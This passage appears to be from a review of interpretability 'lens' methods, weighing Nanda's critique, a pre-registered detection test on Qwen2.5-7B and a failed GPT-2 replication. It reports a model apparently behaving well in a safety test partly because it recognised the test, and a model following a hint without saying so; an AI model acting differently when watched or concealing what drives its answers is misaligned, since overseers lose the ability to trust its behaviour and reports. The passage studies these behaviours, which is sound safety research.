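The experiments on facts and arithmetic best support claims about intermediate steps in Claude, so their failure to replicate matters. Nanda suggests that his factual questions were too easy, since they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. For rhymes and arithmetic, he finds it plausible that the replication contained a mistake or used too weak a model. Either explanation could be right, but for now the evidence for ordered steps comes only from Anthropic's own models.

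Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects many false positives. He was impressed by its output on a prompt with fabricated search results, which showed that the model's activations represented a possible prompt injection, an explanation he had not thought of when he first read the prompt. If researchers use the lens this way and test its suggestions by other means, a misleading word wastes some time but does little harm.

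Nanda also doubts some of the interventions. Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model undergoing a safety test, and its behaviour got worse. They took this as a sign that the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda points out that removing a word's direction may simply stop the model from writing the word. A model that writes "this looks like a test" will probably act differently afterwards, because it can read its own text. The spider experiment avoids this problem because the model gives its answer in the next token, without ever writing "spider".

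### A comparison with word counts

A commenter on Nanda's review reported testing whether a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect when the model followed a hint without saying so. The commenter knew in which cases this had happened and had pre-registered the test, including the margin required for success. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the required margin.

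As a control, the commenter removed the hints and kept the old labels. With no hints to detect, the lens should have scored at chance, and the commenter described its score of 0.591 that way. But the interval around that score is 0.532 to 0.659. If these are AUROCs, as seems likely, chance is 0.5, which is outside the interval. Something in the questions themselves probably helped to predict the labels, and it may also account for part of the 0.746.

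This short report covers only one model and one behaviour, but a pre-registered test against a text baseline and a control is better evidence about detection than a collection of examples. The test suggests that the lens may add a little to what the text provides, but doesn't prove it.

### GPT-2 and common tokens

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) is a blog post by a self-described beginner who compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two small models. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, where the remaining layer was practically a tie.

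The result is weak evidence about the spider or the sums, because the Jacobian lens is meant to show intermediate concepts, and in Claude it also predicts the next token poorly until the last layers. GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable model for the logit lens, as the author notes. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to dismiss because that task is closer to its purpose. The author checked the code carefully, and fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved its typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens. Anyone fitting a lens should therefore check how it treats the opening tokens, where massive activations are common.

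The post is most useful for its warning about token frequency. Both lenses add the same fixed amount to a given token's score, whatever the activation. In GPT-2 this amount correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens start with an advantage. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the Jacobian lens scored better than the other lens at 7 of 11 layers. But it had only nine different top tokens across all 60 test prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces, and it scored well because the next token is often a common one.

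Nanda raises a related doubt about an experiment in which Claude answered in Chinese while the lens showed English words. English tokens may have slightly longer vectors in the output matrix, which would make their scores vary more and rank first more often. He still thinks the results favour the view that Claude represents concepts in English by default.

A pinned-word heatmap can correct for both problems by comparing each rank with the same word's usual rank at that layer in ordinary text. A rank of 50 for "spider" is worth investigating if the word usually ranks 8,000th, while a rank of 5 for "the" is uninformative if that is its usual rank, even though a plot of raw ranks would make "the" look more important. But frequency cannot explain the successful swaps in Claude, because swapping a word that ranked high only because it was common would not have changed the number of legs Claude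 gave.
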